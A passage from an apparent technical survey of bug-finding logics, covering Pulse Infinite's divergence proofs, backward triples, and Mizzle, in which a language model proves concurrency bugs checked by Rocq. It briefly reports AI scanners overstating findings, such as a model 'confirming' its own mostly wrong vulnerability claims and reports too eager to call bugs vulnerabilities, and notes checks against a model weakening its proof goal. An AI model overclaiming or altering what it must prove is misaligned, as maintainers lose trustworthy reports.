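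Raad and colleagues manually searched a public database of security flaws and found 916 from between 2000 and 2022 that were due to non-termination. They counted 4 from 2000 and 28 from 2022, though there was also more code in 2022. They built Pulse Infinite, which extends Meta's analyser Pulse to find such bugs, and a logic called UNTER that justifies the tool's reports. Vanegue and colleagues later developed the tool further and ran it on 50 million lines of open-source code.

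### Why no search can settle the question

A crash happens at a definite step, so a finite run can show it. But no finite run shows that a program never stops, because a program that has run for an hour may still stop in the next minute.

No search can confirm every case in which a program can run forever. Otherwise, we could run the search alongside any program that takes no input and always find out whether the program stops, which would contradict Turing's theorem.

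The claim that a program terminates on every input can't be confirmed by search either. We can build a new program that takes a number n and runs p for n steps. If p has stopped by then, the new program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. It therefore terminates on every input exactly when p never stops. A search that confirmed termination on every input would also confirm that p never stops, which no search can do in general.

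These arguments still allow proofs about individual programs, but these are often hard to find. *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (Fathi, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) still describes verifying termination and non-termination in real-world C programs as difficult.

### A description that repeats

One way to show that a program runs forever is to find a state that repeats. If a program returns to the same line with the same memory, and nothing outside it has changed, it will do the same thing again. *EndWatch*, a 2023 paper, describes a tool that adds checks for repeated states to a program's loops. The tool detected 90% of a set of known non-termination vulnerabilities and 4 previously unknown bugs.

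But some programs run forever without returning to the same state, such as this one from Vanegue and colleagues:

```
int x = 1, y = 0;
while (x) y++;
```

In C, `while (x)` means "while x is not zero". Since x is always 1, the loop never ends, but y changes in every round. If y can grow without limit, no state ever repeats. Even if y were a 32-bit integer that wrapped around, no state would repeat for more than four billion rounds.

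The description "x = 1" does repeat. It is true before the first round, and increasing y doesn't affect it, so it is true before every later round. Vanegue and colleagues call such a description a repeating abstract state, because it stands for many states, here one for each value of y.

Not every description that seems to repeat proves divergence. Consider `while (x > 0) x--`, which always stops because x eventually reaches 0. The incorrectness triple for the body of this loop is

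```
[x > 0]  x := x − 1  [ok: x > 0]
```

This triple is true because the body can reach any positive number v from v + 1. An analyser that treated it as proof of an infinite loop would raise a false alarm. The triple guarantees that each positive number has a predecessor, so we can trace a run backwards from 1 to 2 to 3, as far as we like. An infinite run needs every state to have a successor inside the description, and x = 1 doesn't have one.

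### Backward under-approximate triples

The triple that divergence proofs need is the backward under-approximate triple, which Ascari and colleagues write with double angle brackets. It is true if every state in the presumption can reach some state in the result. With T(s, s′) again meaning that c can take s to s′, the definition is:

```
⟨⟨P⟩⟩ c ⟨⟨Q⟩⟩    for all s: if P(s), then there is an s′
                 such that Q(s′) and T(s, s′)
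```

An incorrectness triple starts from each s′ in Q instead, and requires an s in P that leads to it.

The triple `⟨⟨x > 0⟩⟩ x := x − 1 ⟨⟨x > 0⟩⟩` is false, because x = 1 leads only to x = 0. For the loop that never ends, the triple `⟨⟨x = 1⟩⟩ y := y + 1 ⟨⟨x = 1⟩⟩` is true.

The word "backward" is slightly confusing, since the definition follows the program forwards. It refers to the set of states that P approximates, which we would get by running the program backwards from Q. That set contains all the states that can lead to Q, and P is a subset of it.

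These triples are also called Lisbon triples. According to Ascari and colleagues, Derek Dreyer and Ralf Jung suggested them to O'Hearn as a basis for bug finding at a conference in Lisbon in 2019, but they didn't fit well with Pulse's practice of dropping paths. If `⟨⟨P⟩⟩ c ⟨⟨Q₁ or Q₂⟩⟩` is true, an analyser can't simply drop Q₂, because some states in P may be able to reach only Q₂. Incorrectness triples do allow an analyser to drop Q₂, and O'Hearn chose them for his logic.

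Raad and colleagues found that the conflict hardly matters in practice. They learned from Pulse's lead engineer that the tool keeps each presumption paired with its own result. When it drops Q₂, it also drops the presumption that led there, and what remains is still true as a triple of either kind. They also proved that an incorrectness triple is a backward triple if no smaller presumption would keep it true, because then every state in the presumption can reach the result.

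Nearly all the proof rules are the same for both kinds of triple. The main exception is the consequence rule, which for backward triples lets a proof shrink the presumption and enlarge the result, as in Hoare logic. Hoare's assignment rule, which fails for incorrectness triples, also works for backward triples. For example, `⟨⟨y = 42⟩⟩ x := 42 ⟨⟨x = y⟩⟩` is true.

### The divergence rule

UNTER adds the triple `[P] c [∞]`, which is true if every state in P has at least one infinite run of c. Other runs from the same state may finish. The main rule for loops is:

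```
from   ⟨⟨P and B⟩⟩ c ⟨⟨P and B⟩⟩
infer  [P and B] while B do c [∞]
```

The rule is correct because the backward triple guarantees that, from any state that satisfies P and the loop condition B, one iteration can lead to another state that satisfies both. The program can therefore keep iterating forever.

The proof for the loop with x = 1 is short:

1. Let P be x = 1. The loop condition B is x ≠ 0, which P implies, so "P and B" is just x = 1.
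2. The body changes only y, so `⟨⟨x = 1⟩⟩ y := y + 1 ⟨⟨x = 1⟩⟩`.
3. The divergence rule gives `[x = 1] while x ≠ 0 do y := y + 1 [∞]`.
4. The opening assignments satisfy `⟨⟨true⟩⟩ x := 1; y := 0 ⟨⟨x = 1⟩⟩`. UNTER's sequence rule joins this to step 3, so the complete program can run forever from any starting state.

Raad and colleagues considered a weaker meaning for the divergence triple, which requires an infinite run from at least one state in P. They chose the stronger meaning because developers can then use the presumption to reproduce the problem. They illustrate this with a known vulnerability in Samba, a file-sharing system. The faulty code read data in chunks, taking each chunk's size from the input and adding it to an offset until the offset reached the total size. The presumption in their proof is that the first chunk has size 0 and the total size is greater than 0. Any such input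 leaves the offset at 0 forever. Samba's developers had already fixed the bug by rejecting chunks of size 0.

The rule requires only one way for the loop to continue in each round. A Hoare triple would instead require every outcome of the body to keep the loop going, which is too strict for code that can also stop. For example, one of the bugs that Pulse Infinite found in CryptoPP, a cryptography library, was in a procedure that called `malloc` repeatedly until it succeeded. Since `malloc` may fail every time, the procedure has an infinite run, even though it also has many finite ones. Raad and colleagues submitted a patch that gives up after 10 attempts. A developer might consider this bug less urgent than the one in Samba, because the infinite run requires memory to stay exhausted forever, whereas a single bad input was enough to trigger the Samba bug.

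Raad and colleagues proved that UNTER is sound and complete, so it can prove every true divergence triple. Like O'Hearn's completeness theorem, this result doesn't provide a method for finding the proofs. P can be any set of states, including the set of all states from which the program can run forever.

The logic can guide the search for P. Many analysers repeatedly go through a loop until their description of the state stops changing. With over-approximation, this only means that the description covers everything that can happen. But if the analyser uses backward triples and the description stops changing while the loop condition still holds, this proves divergence. If the description keeps changing, the analyser can give up after a few rounds and report nothing.

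### Working back from an error

Backward triples can also identify inputs that cause ordinary errors. *Revealing Sources of (Memory) Errors via Backward Analysis* (Ascari, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) develops Sufficient Incorrectness Logic for this purpose. The user describes the error, and the rules work backwards through the program to find a presumption such that every state satisfying it can lead to the error.

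They used this program in an earlier version of the paper, with z = 42 as the error:

```
if x is even then
    if y is odd then
        z := 42
```

Any state just before the assignment leads to the error, because the assignment itself produces it. Going back through the two tests adds the conditions that y is odd and x is even. The result is `⟨⟨x is even and y is odd⟩⟩ c ⟨⟨z = 42⟩⟩`, where c is the program. The paths that skip the assignment lead to the error only if z was already 42, and the analysis can drop them from the presumption.

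Incorrectness logic can prove a much less helpful triple:

```
[z = 11]  c  [ok: z = 42 and x is even and y is odd]
```

This is true, because a program that starts with z = 11 can reach each of those final states. But a tester who relied only on the presumption might start with z = 11, x = 0 and y = 0, and see no error. Ascari and colleagues acknowledge that tools such as Pulse would also report the path conditions, so the practical advantage is probably smaller than the example suggests. Their logic also formalises a step that Meta's security analysers, including Zoncolan and Pysa, already performed.

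Working backwards from every conceivable error could waste much effort on errors that no input causes. Bruni and colleagues address this in *U-Turn*, published in January 2026, by combining forward and backward passes. The forward pass uses incorrectness logic to find errors that the program can reach. The backward pass then looks for the presumptions responsible, using the forward proof to select the rule to apply at each point. In the example, the forward pass would find that the assignment makes z = 42 reachable, and the backward pass could retrace that branch and ignore the others.

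*A Program Logic for Under-approximating Worst-case Resource Usage* (Jin and Wang, 2025, revised January 2026) extends both kinds of triple to describe how much of a resource a program can consume. This is relevant to loops that terminate but take far too long, such as a thousand years. A divergence proof can't identify such a loop as a bug because it does terminate, even though for users it is hardly different from one that never stops.

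### How Pulse Infinite finds loops

Pulse Infinite doesn't search for an arbitrary P. It goes round each loop a few times, three by default, and looks for a description that has already repeated. The following procedure adapts one of Vanegue and colleagues' examples:

```
void spin(int x, int y) {
    while (y < 100) {
        if (y >= 50) y++;
        else x++;
    }
}
```

The check works as follows:

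1. Enter the loop, which requires y < 100, and record that condition.
2. Follow the branch that increases x, which adds the condition y < 50.
3. On returning to the top of the loop, compare the conditions with those from earlier visits. Ignore variables that don't appear in any condition, here x.
4. Go round once more if necessary. The conditions are again y < 100 and y < 50, and y hasn't changed, so report an infinite loop.

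The procedure does run forever whenever y starts below 50. The repetition is visible only if x is ignored, because x has a different value in every round. Dropping that value enlarges the result, which the consequence rule for backward triples allows.

Pulse simplifies its formulas as it goes, so if a program sets i to 0 and then tests `i < 20`, Pulse normally recognises that the test is always true and discards it. Pulse Infinite needs to compare these conditions, so the developers made it store loop conditions separately in their original form.

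Stopping after three rounds seems to miss few bugs on small programs. On the developers' own benchmarks, the tool found 14 of the 15 bugs that it found with a limit of 20. On OpenSSL, however, raising the limit from 3 to 20 increased the number of alerts from 12 to 27 and the analysis time from 1 minute 26 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds. Vanegue and colleagues call the increase in alerts moderate, which seems an understatement. They don't report how many of the extra alerts were real.

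Pulse Infinite can record an infinite loop in a procedure's summary, as Pulse does with memory errors. It can then check whether a caller meets the conditions for the loop. This check helped Vanegue and colleagues decide which alerts in the Linux kernel to examine first.

### How it finds endless recursion

A procedure can also run forever by calling itself. Pulse Infinite reports this if a procedure ends up calling itself with the same arguments, and the memory those arguments lead to is also the same. The calls may pass through other procedures on the way, as in this variation on an example from Vanegue and colleagues:

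```
void h(int *a, int *b) { f(b, a); }

void g(int *c, int *d) {
    if (*c > *d)
        h(d, c);
}

void f(int *x, int *y) {
    int *z = malloc(sizeof *z);
    if (z != NULL) {
        g(x, y);
        free(z);
    }
}
```

To analyse f, the tool needs a summary of g, which needs a summary of h. When the tool reaches the call to f inside h, it is still analysing f and has no summary of it, so it records "calls f with b and a" in the summary of h. In the summary of g, this becomes "calls f with c and d, if `*c > *d`", because g swaps its arguments before calling h. Back in f, it becomes "calls f with x and y, if `*x > *y`".

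These are the arguments f started with, and nothing has changed the memory at x and y. The frame rule lets the proof ignore the new cell at z. So if `*x > *y` and every `malloc` succeeds, the calls never end. On a real machine the program would probably run out of stack space and crash, which is still a bug.

### An unexpected tag in MP4Box

MP4Box is a multimedia toolkit with almost a million lines of C. One of its procedures, `svg_dump_path`, goes through the points of a drawn path. Slightly shortened, its loop looks like this:

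```
for (i = 0; i < path->n_points; ) {
    switch (path->tags[i]) {
    case GF_PATH_CURVE_ON:
    case GF_PATH_CLOSE:        ...  i++;     break;
    case GF_PATH_CURVE_CONIC:  ...  i += 2;  break;
    case GF_PATH_CURVE_CUBIC:  ...  i += 3;  break;
    }
}
```

Different kinds of curve use different numbers of points, so each case has to increase i itself instead of leaving it to the `for` line. If a point has any other tag, no case applies, i stays the same, and the loop examines the same point again. The repeating description is that i is less than the number of points and the tag at i is not one of the four. Vanegue and colleagues suggest adding a default case that returns an error.

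The proof shows that the procedure never finishes if it receives such a tag, but not that the rest of MP4Box can supply one. Raad and colleagues encountered this problem when they reported bugs in the library libxml2. Its maintainers replied that the program might never execute the faulty branches and suggested deleting them. The researchers also classified some of their OpenSSL reports as latent errors.

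### 287 alerts in 50 million lines

Raad and colleagues first compared an early version of Pulse Infinite with DynamiTe, which they considered the best existing tool. On 40 small programs that can run forever, Pulse Infinite found the bug in 15 and DynamiTe in 19. Pulse Infinite raised no false alarms on these benchmarks, while DynamiTe raised four. Pulse Infinite's main advantage is that it can analyse large projects. Raad and colleagues asked the developers of other tools whether their tools could do this, and none said yes. Some of those tools handle only programs without procedure calls, and others need a `main` procedure, which libraries don't have.

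Vanegue and colleagues ran the newer version on 23 open-source projects with 50.1 million lines in total, leaving out test code when they counted the findings. They examined the alerts by hand. The results for a few of the projects, and for all of them together, were as follows:

| Project | Lines | Time | Alerts | Judged bugs | Intended infinite loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 26 million | 10 min 35 s | 22 | 7 | 2 |
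| Wireshark | 5.6 million | 6 min 25 s | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| BDE | 4.03 million | 1 min 44 s | 17 | 0 | 12 |
| Comdb2 | 856,000 | 1 min 49 s | 48 | 3 | 7 |
| OpenSSL | 804,000 | 1 min 26 s | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| libxml2 | 300,000 | 57 s | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| All 23 projects | 50.1 million | – | 287 | 39 | 36 |

Pulse Infinite is fast enough for code review, but only about one alert in seven was a bug. Vanegue and colleagues report 203 false positives in their text, but subtracting the bugs and intended loops from the alerts in their table leaves 212, and they don't explain the difference. By either count, more than 70% of the alerts were false.

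They call this number very small given the scale of the experiment, about one false alarm for every 240,000 lines of code. That is fair when judging the total work, because a few people managed to check all the alerts. It is less reassuring for a developer who receives an alert, particularly in Wireshark, where 60 of the 63 alerts were false.

### Where the false alarms came from

UNTER guarantees no false positives, but only if the analyser models the program accurately. Vanegue and colleagues report inaccuracies where a loop depends on a library function whose code the tool doesn't have, or on initial conditions that the analysis fails to capture.

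For example, the loop `while (next_item(list)) count++` might call `next_item` from an unknown library. The real function returns null at the end of the list, so the loop stops. If the tool assumes that the function can return anything, then the function could return a non-null value on every call, and the tool can prove that the loop may run forever. That proof doesn't hold for the program with the real function, so the alarm is false. Writing a model of the function by hand can prevent the alarm, and Vanegue and colleagues found that this would eliminate many of the false positives.

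Pulse-X also raised false alarms because of unknown code, but half of its new reports on OpenSSL were confirmed bugs. Divergence may be more sensitive to this problem. An unknown function has to misbehave only once to cause a crash, but it has to misbehave in every iteration to cause an infinite loop, and real library functions are often written so that they don't misbehave indefinitely.

The tool correctly reported that the 36 intended loops could run forever. Many were threads that wait for the next event in a queue, or code that waits for a user to type something. The intended loops account for nearly half of the 75 alerts that the reviewers didn't consider false. The theorem doesn't cover what the programmer intended, so a person has to decide whether an infinite loop violates the specification.

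That decision can be difficult. Vanegue and colleagues present one loop in a Linux driver for FTDI hardware as a bug. The loop checks whether there is room for a command, and if not, it sleeps for 100 milliseconds and tries again. It stops if the device is disconnected. This closely resembles the waiting loops that they counted as intended, including code that waits for another thread to release a lock. Neither UNTER nor Pulse Infinite handles several threads, so Pulse Infinite can't establish whether another thread will eventually make room.

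### Recursion checks at Meta

Meta has used only the recursion check during code review, on a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines in Hack, a typed variant of PHP. Vanegue and colleagues report that after several weeks the check had stopped tens of endlessly recursive functions from entering the codebase, with "virtually no false positives". More than half of the issues involved two or more methods that called each other, usually two or three. Infer's documentation now lists mutual recursion cycles among the problems that Pulse reports.

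On the open-source projects, which were in C and C++, the recursion check raised seven alerts, and only one was a bug. That bug was in the image library libpng, where a procedure that reads a byte calls itself again whenever the system interrupts it, with no limit on the number of attempts. Given this result, the recursion check can't be assumed to be more accurate than the loop check, even though its requirement that arguments and memory be the same is strict and hardly anyone writes endless recursion on purpose.

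Pulse Infinite's success at Meta therefore probably depended heavily on the code it examined. Vanegue and colleagues point out that Hack's complicated rules for deciding which method a call refers to can surprise developers. A developer may think a method calls a different one when it actually calls itself. Such mistakes are easy to recognise once flagged, and a reviewer sees the alert while the author still remembers the change. However, the figures come from people involved in building the tool, and include neither the exact number of reports nor a fix rate.

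## Mizzle: proofs for bugs that language models report

RacerDX, Pulse-X and Pulse Infinite follow fixed procedures, so their designers could prove theorems about the tools' reports. Nobody has such a theorem for a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text and code. But language models have become good at finding bugs, and developers need a way to tell which reported bugs are real.

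*Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, July 2026) proposes making the language model prove each bug it reports. The proofs use a logic designed for this purpose, also called Mizzle, and a separate program checks every step. The paper's revised version tests the idea with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### A flood of reports at curl

curl is an open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, and his fellow maintainers began paying rewards for security vulnerabilities in 2019. By July 2025 they had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, but the quality of the reports had dropped. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were "AI slop". Only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

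The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, called this an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". LWN's *Stenberg* quotes him on the "serious mental toll" of false reports, some of which took a long time to debunk.

Moine and colleagues cite the end of the rewards as evidence of the problem they want to solve. But false reports soon became much rarer at curl. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. By October, he considered the slop "practically gone" (*ignore the slop*, 2026), although all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI.

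The main difficulty now is the number of reports. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes all the key maintainers as overloaded. Since 26 October the curl project has required people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. A filter for false reports would still save the maintainers some work, but probably less than it would have in 2025.

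### Opinions and reproductions

The easiest way to filter a model's bug reports is to have a second model check them. Moine and colleagues object that this guarantees nothing, and even a confident verdict can be wrong. In May 2026, Stenberg published the results of a scan of curl by Anthropic's model Mythos. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team agreed with only one, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. Three of the others described limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Mythos had confirmed its own findings, so this is only indirect evidence about checks by a second model.

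A stricter filter is a test that reproduces the bug, like the crashing files that SAGE produced. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, relied on such tests in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). The seven finalist teams' systems used language models to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software automatically (DARPA, 2025). Under the organisers' scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025), the systems could earn points for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and for assessing descriptions of possible ones.

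According to a summary by Theori, one of the finalists, a proof of vulnerability earned 2 points, a patch earned 6, and judging whether a static analyser's warning was true earned 1. Submissions lost up to half their value over time, and faulty or duplicate patches reduced an accuracy multiplier.

A "proof of vulnerability" was a test rather than a mathematical proof. Trail of Bits, another finalist, defines it in *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) as an input that crashes the program or triggers a sanitizer, a checker that watches for errors such as invalid memory accesses while the program runs. A patch earned far more points with such an input than without one, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). The organisers could also award points for an opinion without evidence, presumably because they had planted vulnerabilities and, unlike a maintainer,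 knew the right answers.

In the AIxCC final, the systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. According to the organisers' slides, each successful task cost about $152 and the success rate was 77%, but that rate assumed 70 planted vulnerabilities, a total that DARPA later corrected.

Reproduction works well for a crash that happens whenever the program receives a certain input. Stenberg finds that reports to curl now often include good reproducing tests, which used to take people a lot of work. Moine and colleagues are more concerned about multithreaded programs, where a bug may appear only if the threads take their steps in a rare order. A tool can force that order and replay the failure. But the replay covers only the current implementation of each library, and a library's specification may allow other behaviour that also causes the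 bug.

### A stack that loses a value

Moine and colleagues' main example is a stack, a collection from which a program always removes the newest item first. The code is in OCaml, a programming language whose version 5 can run threads in parallel. The stack `t` holds a list, and this function is supposed to add the value `v` to it:

```
let rec push t v =
  let xs = Atomic.get t in
  let ys = v :: xs in
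  if not (Atomic.compare_and_set t (Atomic.get t) ys)
  then push t v
```

The function reads the current list `xs` and builds a new list `ys` with `v` in front. The command `compare_and_set t old new` then stores `new` in `t`, but only if `t` still contains `old`. No other thread can interrupt between the check and the store. If `t` has changed, `push` starts again.

The mistake is the second `Atomic.get t`. The comparison should use `xs`, the list that `push` read at the start. Because `push` reads `t` again just before comparing, it misses any change that another thread made between the two reads.

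In the test program, thread A pushes 2 and then pops a value, while thread B pushes 1 and then pops a value. Neither pop should find the stack empty, because each thread pops only after its own push, and an assertion checks this. The following order of steps makes it fail:

| Step | Thread | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reads the empty list and builds [2] | [] |
| 2 | B | reads the empty list and builds [1] | [] |
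| 3 | B | reads the empty list again, compares, and stores [1] | [1] |
| 4 | A | reads [1], compares it with [1], and stores [2] | [2] |
| 5 | A | pops 2, and its assertion passes | [] |
| 6 | B | finds nothing to pop, and its assertion fails | [] |

A overwrites B's value in step 4. This can happen only if A's first read comes before B stores its list and A's second read comes after. On an eight-core computer, Moine and colleagues often needed more than a thousand runs to see the failure. A maintainer who tried the test a few hundred times could easily conclude that the report was false.

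### Replaying the run as a proof

Mizzle works inside Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs). The language model chooses an order of execution steps that leads to the bug and writes a proof that the program under analysis can follow that order. Rocq accepts the proof only if each of its steps is valid, so nobody has to trust the model.

At each point, the proof describes what every thread is about to do, what the memory contains, and what it still has to show. Just before A overwrites B's value, the description is as follows, in simplified notation:

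```
thread A      compare_and_set t [1] [2]
thread B      assert (pop t finds a value)
memory        t ↦ [1]
to show       some thread is stuck
```

Mizzle has one rule for a successful `compare_and_set` and another for a failed one. The rule for success requires the memory to contain the expected value. Here the stored and expected values are both [1], so the rule applies, and the memory becomes `t ↦ [2]`.

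If the code were correct, A would compare the memory with the empty list it had read in step 1. The rule for success would not apply, so A would have to restart its push and the proof could not continue to step 5. A model that misread the code might still write a persuasive explanation of the bug, but Rocq would reject the proof.

The statement that the model has to prove is called `goal`. Leaving out the details about memory, its definition for a program state c and a kind of bug P is

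```
goal(c)    if P(c),
           or if there is a c′ such that c → c′ and goal(c′)
```

where c → c′ means that one thread can take one step from c to c′. A proof can use the second line only finitely many times before it reaches a state with the bug. Unlike an incorrectness triple, which covers every state in its result, the proof needs only one run that goes wrong.

Each rule mentions only the thread that takes a step and the memory it uses, and a form of the frame rule keeps everything else unchanged. This also lets a proof use a library function's specification instead of going through its code. One proof can cover many inputs, such as arrays of every size from 2 up.

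### Soundness and completeness

Moine and colleagues proved two theorems about Mizzle in Rocq. Let init(e) be the starting state of a program e, and let →* stand for any finite number of steps:

```
Soundness       if Mizzle proves that e has the bug P, then there
                is a c such that init(e) →* c and P(c)

Completeness    if init(e) →* c and P(c), then Mizzle can prove
                that e has the bug P
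```

Soundness guarantees that any bug proved in Mizzle is a true positive. Completeness guarantees that Mizzle has the rules needed to prove any real bug a model reports, though the model still has to find the proof.

Mizzle's completeness theorem covers only bugs that don't depend on particular memory addresses. The proof rules follow the program's steps, but the program doesn't control which addresses it gets for new memory, so a proof can't specify them either. It can reproduce a run only up to a renaming of the addresses. Similarly, Pulse-X's manifest errors can't require `malloc` to return a particular address.

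### Three kinds of bug

Users of Mizzle can define P themselves. Moine and colleagues provide three definitions.

A program is **stuck** if one of its threads hasn't finished but can't take another step. In the paper's model of OCaml, a program gets stuck when an assertion fails or when it reads past the end of an array.

A **memory race** is a data race in which at least one of the two accesses is not atomic. An access is atomic if the programmer has marked it as safe for several threads to make at once. Every access to `t` in the faulty stack is atomic, so the stack has no memory race and a race detector would not find its bug.

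The third kind is **non-linearizability**. A data structure is linearizable if each operation appears to happen at a single instant between its call and its return. The faulty stack can produce this history:

1. One thread calls push 1 and another calls push 2, and both calls return.
2. A pop returns 2.
3. Another pop finds the stack empty.

Whichever push happened first, the stack should have held two values before the first pop and one before the second. No order of instants is consistent with the history, so the stack is not linearizable.

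This definition places the fault in the stack. The failed assertion was in one test program, and such a program might itself be at fault, for instance by tampering with the stack's internal data. For non-linearizability, Moine and colleagues use a "most general client", which can make any number of overlapping calls with any valid arguments but can't do anything else to the stack.

### Reasoning thread by thread

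In 2022, before Mizzle, Azalea Raad and other researchers published concurrent incorrectness separation logic (CISL), an incorrectness logic for programs with several threads. They intended it as a foundation for automatic tools such as RacerD. CISL analyses each thread on its own, which avoids having to examine the enormous number of possible interleavings.

Moine and colleagues explain that CISL distinguishes three categories of bug. The simplest are local bugs, such as a use after free within a single thread. Such a bug can occur even if no other thread runs in the meantime.

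Some bugs need a particular order of steps but no exchange of information between threads, as when one thread frees a block before another writes to it. CISL can detect these and local bugs, but not the remaining kind, in which one thread goes wrong because of data it received from another. The stack bug seems to be of this kind, because A's comparison succeeds only after A has read the list that B stored.

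A later version, concurrent adversarial separation logic, handles this category by letting each thread assume that the others take certain actions. Its proofs must also record the interleavings each thread assumes. Neither logic is claimed to be complete, and both cover a simple language without functions.

Mizzle is better suited than thread-by-thread reasoning to checking a reported bug, because the language model has already proposed an interleaving and Mizzle doesn't need to avoid them. Thread-by-thread reasoning is better suited to an automatic search. CISL and its successor also cover errors with freed memory, which Mizzle does not, because OCaml programs never free memory themselves. Mizzle could not have checked the curl reports that helped to motivate it, because curl is written in C.

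### Tests with Claude Opus 5.5

Moine and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 small programs with known bugs and asked it to prove that each program was faulty. It could send proofs to Rocq and correct them when Rocq rejected them. They ran each case three times, and the model succeeded every time:

| Kind of bug | Programs | Successful runs | Mean cost | Most expensive program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
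| Memory race | 34 | 102 of 102 | $0.43 | $1.00 |
| Non-linearizability | 23 | 69 of 69 | $0.71 | $1.10 |

They translated the programs with memory races from DataRaceBench, a public collection of test cases, and made the others by planting bugs in standard data structures. They prepared proof guides for the model using 27 of the 57 programs, and added the other 30 only after finishing the guides. Each program took five minutes or less on average.

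To find one of the races, the model had to work out which iterations of a parallel loop change the same cell. An earlier loop fills an array with positions, and each parallel iteration changes the cell at its own position and the cell 12 places further on. Iteration 0 has position 521, so it changes cells 521 and 533. Iteration 5 has position 533, so it races with iteration 0.

The model first needed to describe the array after the loop that fills it. The most convenient description recorded only that the array existed, not that its first position was 521. To keep that fact, the model worked through the first iterations of the loop one at a time in all three runs, and used the vaguer description for the rest. O'Hearn's advice that analysers should remember information along a path also applied here.

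The perfect score is impressive, but the task was easier than checking real reports. The model knew that every program was faulty, though not where the bug was. It may also have seen DataRaceBench in training. Moine and colleagues describe the planted bugs as relatively simple and didn't set out to measure how well models find bugs. Since every program was faulty, the tests also don't measure how much effort a model would put into trying to prove a bug that isn't there.

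Ordinary tools could have confirmed most of the races. ThreadSanitizer, which looks for races while a program runs, detected 31 of the 34 when Moine and colleagues ran each program 100 times, though it detected two of those 31 in fewer than 5% of the runs. A proof seems most useful here when the failure is very rare, or when a library's specification allows it but the current version happens to prevent it.

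### Two bugs in Saturn

The experiment with Saturn, an OCaml library of data structures for multithreaded programs, was closer to real use. Moine and colleagues asked the model to find linearizability bugs in version 1.0.0 and prove them. It found two previously unknown bugs, and the researchers reported both to the library's developers.

One bug is in a queue with a maximum size. To add an item, a thread first links it to the end of the queue and then moves a marker to the new end. If another thread calls `is_full` between these two steps, the function uses the marker's old position and can return false even though the queue is full.

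The other bug affects the `length` function of Saturn's hash table and skip list, which share a counter. While one thread is adding an item, others can help it finish. If a helper does not report the addition to a thread that is computing the length, that thread may count the item's later removal but not its addition, and return the wrong size.

The model also wrote short test programs that reproduced both bugs. The `length` bug appeared in only about 1 in 20,000 runs, even with a program designed to trigger it. A proof is far more useful here than for most of the DataRaceBench programs, because someone who ran the test a few thousand times would probably see nothing wrong.

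### Trusting the model of OCaml

A Mizzle proof is about a program in MizzleLang, a mathematical model of part of OCaml 5. MizzleLang is adapted from ZooLang, which other researchers developed for proving OCaml programs correct. A proven bug is guaranteed to exist in the original program only if MizzleLang matches OCaml and the tool that translates the code works correctly.

The match is not exact. Integers in MizzleLang can grow without limit, whereas those in OCaml wrap around. Suppose a program contains

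```
if x + 1 > max_int then error
```

where `max_int` is the largest OCaml integer. If x has that value, MizzleLang reaches the error, but in OCaml x + 1 wraps around to a negative number and the program continues. A proof of this error would be valid in Rocq and still be a false positive. Such cases are probably rare, and the small numbers in the test programs make them unlikely there.

MizzleLang also assumes that all threads see each write as soon as it happens. Real processors can delay writes. Suppose x and y start at 0, and one thread sets x to 1 and then reads y, while another sets y to 1 and then reads x. In MizzleLang, at least one thread must read 1, but on real hardware both can read 0. Mizzle can't prove a bug that depends on such weak memory behaviour, so the assumption causes false negatives. It causes no false positives, because OCaml allows every order of steps that MizzleLang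 does.

The specification can also be wrong. To judge linearizability, Moine and colleagues had to tell the model how each data structure should behave when only one thread uses it. If they had described a queue incorrectly, the model could have proved a "bug" in correct code.

Their specification for parallel loops is also debatable, because it lets all the iterations run at the same time, while the real library groups neighbouring iterations and runs those in each group in order. In one of the DataRaceBench programs, the two iterations that race belong to the same group under the default settings, so ThreadSanitizer never detected a race. Moine and colleagues argue that the group size is a performance setting and that a program's correctness shouldn't depend on it. This seems right, but a developer who uses the default settings would get a report of a race that can't currently happen.

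Someone also has to check that the model proved the right statement. Moine and colleagues forbade the model to weaken or restate it, and inspected the finished proofs by hand to check that it hadn't. They also checked that the proofs didn't rely on unapproved assumptions.

### Real bugs that hardly matter

A bug can be real and still not be worth a maintainer's time. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. Each came with a reproducing test. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

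| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these advised the maintainers to replace correct code with a version that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified real problems, but only 5 of them were vulnerabilities. Stenberg considers the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. He adds that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, and that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

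Machine-checked proofs could have removed at most the four reports that were not bugs. The 36 reports of ordinary bugs would have remained, because the behaviour they describe really happens. Whether those bugs count as vulnerabilities depends on the maintainers' criteria, and the curl project has been gradually raising its requirements for the lowest severity level.

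## Neural networks and learned controllers

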